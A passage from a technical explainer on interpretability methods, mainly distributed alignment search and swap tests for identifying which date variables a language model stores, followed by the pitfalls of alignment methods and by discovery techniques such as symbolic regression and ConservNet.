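| 4 objects | rectangle and two squares | 4 | 4 | below 4 |

The answer matches "one more object" in the three cases where the two variables make different predictions. Both variables predict the wrong answer in two of the other cases, so neither fully explains the answers. The original swap between images with one and two objects could not distinguish the variables, because both predict 2.

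### Distributed alignment search, step by step

DAS narrows a swap down to a few directions and ties it to a proposed variable. For the date questions, it would work like this:

1. **Propose a variable.** Suppose that some location in the network holds the start date s, and that the answer is e − s, where e is the end date.
2. **Pair the inputs.** Take a base problem and a source problem, and calculate the answer for the source's start date and the base's end date.
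3. **Rotate the axes.** Choose new perpendicular axes for the activation space, starting at random, and set aside the first k.
4. **Swap the coordinates.** Replace the base's first k coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. **Train the rotation.** Adjust the axes to make the answer from step 2 more probable, without changing the network's weights.
6. **Score it.** Run the swap on new pairs and count how often the output matches the predicted answer.

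If the rows of W are the first k axes, the edited activation is

h′ = h_base + Wᵀ(W h_source − W h_base)

With four dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, W has 9,216 entries.

Fadnavis and colleagues call their second method DAS, but it leaves out the proposed variable, the pairs and the swap. Their training objective depends only on how much a deletion damages the correct answer. A network that stores the start date, the duration or just the type of question could give the same result, so the method can't show which of these the network stores.

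### Dates that separate rival variables

Probes can't show which variable the model uses either. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested many candidate variables for arithmetic in three language models and decoded 89% of the 1,620 combinations it tried. Most pairs of variables shared directions more than expected by chance, partly because they are functions of the same digits. Start date, start month and duration overlap in the same way.

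Swaps can separate them if the pairs are chosen well. Suppose the base problem is March 5 to June 10, where the answer is 97 days. The table shows the predicted answer after a swap, depending on what the swapped subspace holds, and assumes a year without a leap day.

| Source problem | Source's own answer | If it holds the start date | If it holds only the start month | If it holds the duration |
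|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 to July 1 | 72 | 51 | 66 | 72 |
| March 20 to July 1 | 103 | 82 | 97 | 103 |
| March 5 to July 1 | 118 | 97 | 97 | 118 |
| April 20 to July 26 | 97 | 51 | 66 | 97 |

The first source separates all three variables. If the output becomes 51, the network has combined the source's start date with the base's end date. If it becomes 66, only the month has changed, as though the base problem now started on April 5.

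Each of the other sources shares a value with the base. March 20 is in the same month as March 5, so swapping the month should leave the answer at 97. The third source has the same start date, and the fourth has the same duration. If the two inputs share the value of the proposed variable and the swap still changes the answer, that is evidence against the variable, or at least shows that the subspace also contains something else.

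Fadnavis and colleagues suggest that their four directions carry a difference between months. A pair of shorter intervals could test this. January 5 to February 10 and February 5 to March 10 are both one month and five days, but the first lasts 36 days and the second 33. Suppose we use the first as the base and swap in the subspace's value from the second. If the subspace holds "one month and five days" and the network adds the month lengths later, the answer should stay at 36. If the subspace holds the number of days, the answer should become 33.

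For a fair comparison, researchers should train a separate rotation for each candidate, with the same number of dimensions, at the same location and on the same number of pairs. They should then score every candidate on new dates for which the predictions differ. Start date and start month could both pass, since a network might store the month and the day separately. The month would then be part of the variable the network uses.

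A test is also useful only if the model correctly answers the base problem, the source problem and the new problem that the swap creates. If it answers each one correctly 42% of the time, independently of the others, only about 7% of randomly chosen combinations qualify.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) partly makes such a comparison for months and weekdays in the language model Llama. The model might place months on a twelve-part circle, or it might use ordinary addition, calculating six months after August as 8 + 6 = 14 and then turning 14 into February. The paper favours base-10 addition. Its DAS subspaces for months and weekdays overlap with directions that represent numbers in addition problems, but only with those that repeat every ten numbers or fewer. The overlap connects calendar reasoning to ordinary numbers, but date swaps like those above would test more directly how the model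 uses those numbers.

### How alignment methods can mislead

DAS uses a rotation, which limits how far it can rearrange the information in an activation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) removed that limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under fairly general assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

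Like a powerful probe, a flexible map can compute the proposed variable itself from the activation. It can then swap the variable's value and construct an activation that makes the network give the required answer. A rotation is much less able to do this, but a high score is still more convincing if the same search fails on a network with random weights and for a variable with shuffled values.

Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a rotation can activate a normally constant direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v. The first is −1 for the base input and +1 for the source input, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is 0 for every input. Swapping along the diagonal between the two axes changes the base from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the output. Swapping the whole activation would give (1,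 0) and leave the output unchanged. Whole-activation swaps are therefore a useful check on any subspace that DAS finds.

DAS can also find the answer instead of the variable that leads to it. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) examined DAS subspaces for four kinds of arithmetic problem. About 10% of their squared length lay along the directions that the model uses to output digits. Removing that part almost eliminated the subspaces' control over the answer, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions left much of it. The digit directions weren't enough to control the answer on their own, so the subspaces contained more than a copy of the output. The fourth source in the table helps with this problem for dates because it has a different start date but the same answer.

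The effect of a swap also depends on the layer and examples chosen. Reblitz-Richardson found that swaps can have effects in seemingly random directions when the measured outcome is already at its maximum. A swap can also fail because it comes after the model has computed its answer. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a variable, unless another swap that is expected to work does work at that layer.

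Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can affect a conclusion. Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit that completes sentences about two people, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced an explanation, and 73.2% of pairs of explanations disagreed. The most common explanation placed the circuit in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. When Mahale held circuit size fixed and left it out of the explanation, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Mahale studied circuits in one model on one task, so these figures don't apply directly to DAS, but they are a good reason to report results for several layers, subspace sizes and training runs.

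Some variables will remain inseparable even with perfect experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability evidence identifies an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. Better date pairs can separate start month from start date. But no swap can distinguish the day of the year from the number of days left in it, because each determines the other.

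### Searching without a candidate

All these tests require someone to think of the right variable first. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish verifying a concept a researcher already has in mind from discovering a new one. Several methods are designed for discovery, but only some have worked inside trained networks.

One of them is symbolic regression. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer et al., 2020) applied it to the internal messages of networks trained to predict how particles move, and recovered known force laws. The training favored messages that used only a few numbers, which makes formulas easier to find. The symbolic regression on planetary orbits used a model's predictions instead of its activations.

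For dates, one could look for a formula that gives each coordinate of a DAS subspace in terms of the start and end dates. But DAS determines only the subspace, not the axes within it. If two coordinates hold the month and the day, rotating them by 45° gives two mixtures that work equally well in a swap but have less obvious formulas. One would therefore have to search over rotations as well as formulas.

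Another approach is to train a new network to find what a group of examples has in common. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, introduced ConservNet, which receives data in groups that share an unknown constant, such as points along one orbit. It learns a function F by minimising, for each group,

Var(F(x)) + |Q − Var(F(x + noise))|

The first term makes F constant within the group. The second term requires F to vary by a set amount Q when random noise disturbs the data, so F cannot give the same value for everything.

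With 20 groups of 100 points, ConservNet found functions that closely matched the true invariants of several simulated systems. For planetary orbits, it found angular momentum first, and energy only after Ha and Jeong held angular momentum fixed. It also found an energy-like quantity in a single recording of a real double pendulum. But each trained copy finds only one invariant, and these experiments used raw data instead of another network's activations. The closest equivalent inside trained networks is Bao's search for conserved functions in models of pendulum videos.

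To use ConservNet inside a language model, researchers would need to group activations without assuming in advance which variable the model uses. They could do this with swaps, keeping one base problem fixed, copying in the whole activation at the same location from each of many source problems, and grouping the sources by the answer the model then gives. If all sources that start in April lead to one answer and all that start in May lead to another, the location probably supplies the month. If the sources within each group have nothing obvious in common, ConservNet could search their activations for a shared quantity. Researchers would then have to test that quantity with new swaps, because a function can be constant within each group without being the one the model computes.

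Unsupervised subspace decomposition starts from activations alone. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026; a different Huang) divide the activation space into perpendicular subspaces in which activations tend to have close neighbours. The idea is that inputs sharing the value of one variable lie close together in the subspace that holds it, even if they differ in most other respects. They applied the method to language models and used swaps to compare the subspaces with variables in known GPT-2 circuits. Fadnavis and colleagues expect some of these subspaces to overlap with their four directions, but did not run the method on dates.

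Joshi and colleagues describe another method for analyzing language-model activations, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. It can't separate concepts that always change together. For example, if the two date problems in each pair always had the same end date, any change in the start date would also change the duration, and the method couldn't determine which of the two the model stores.
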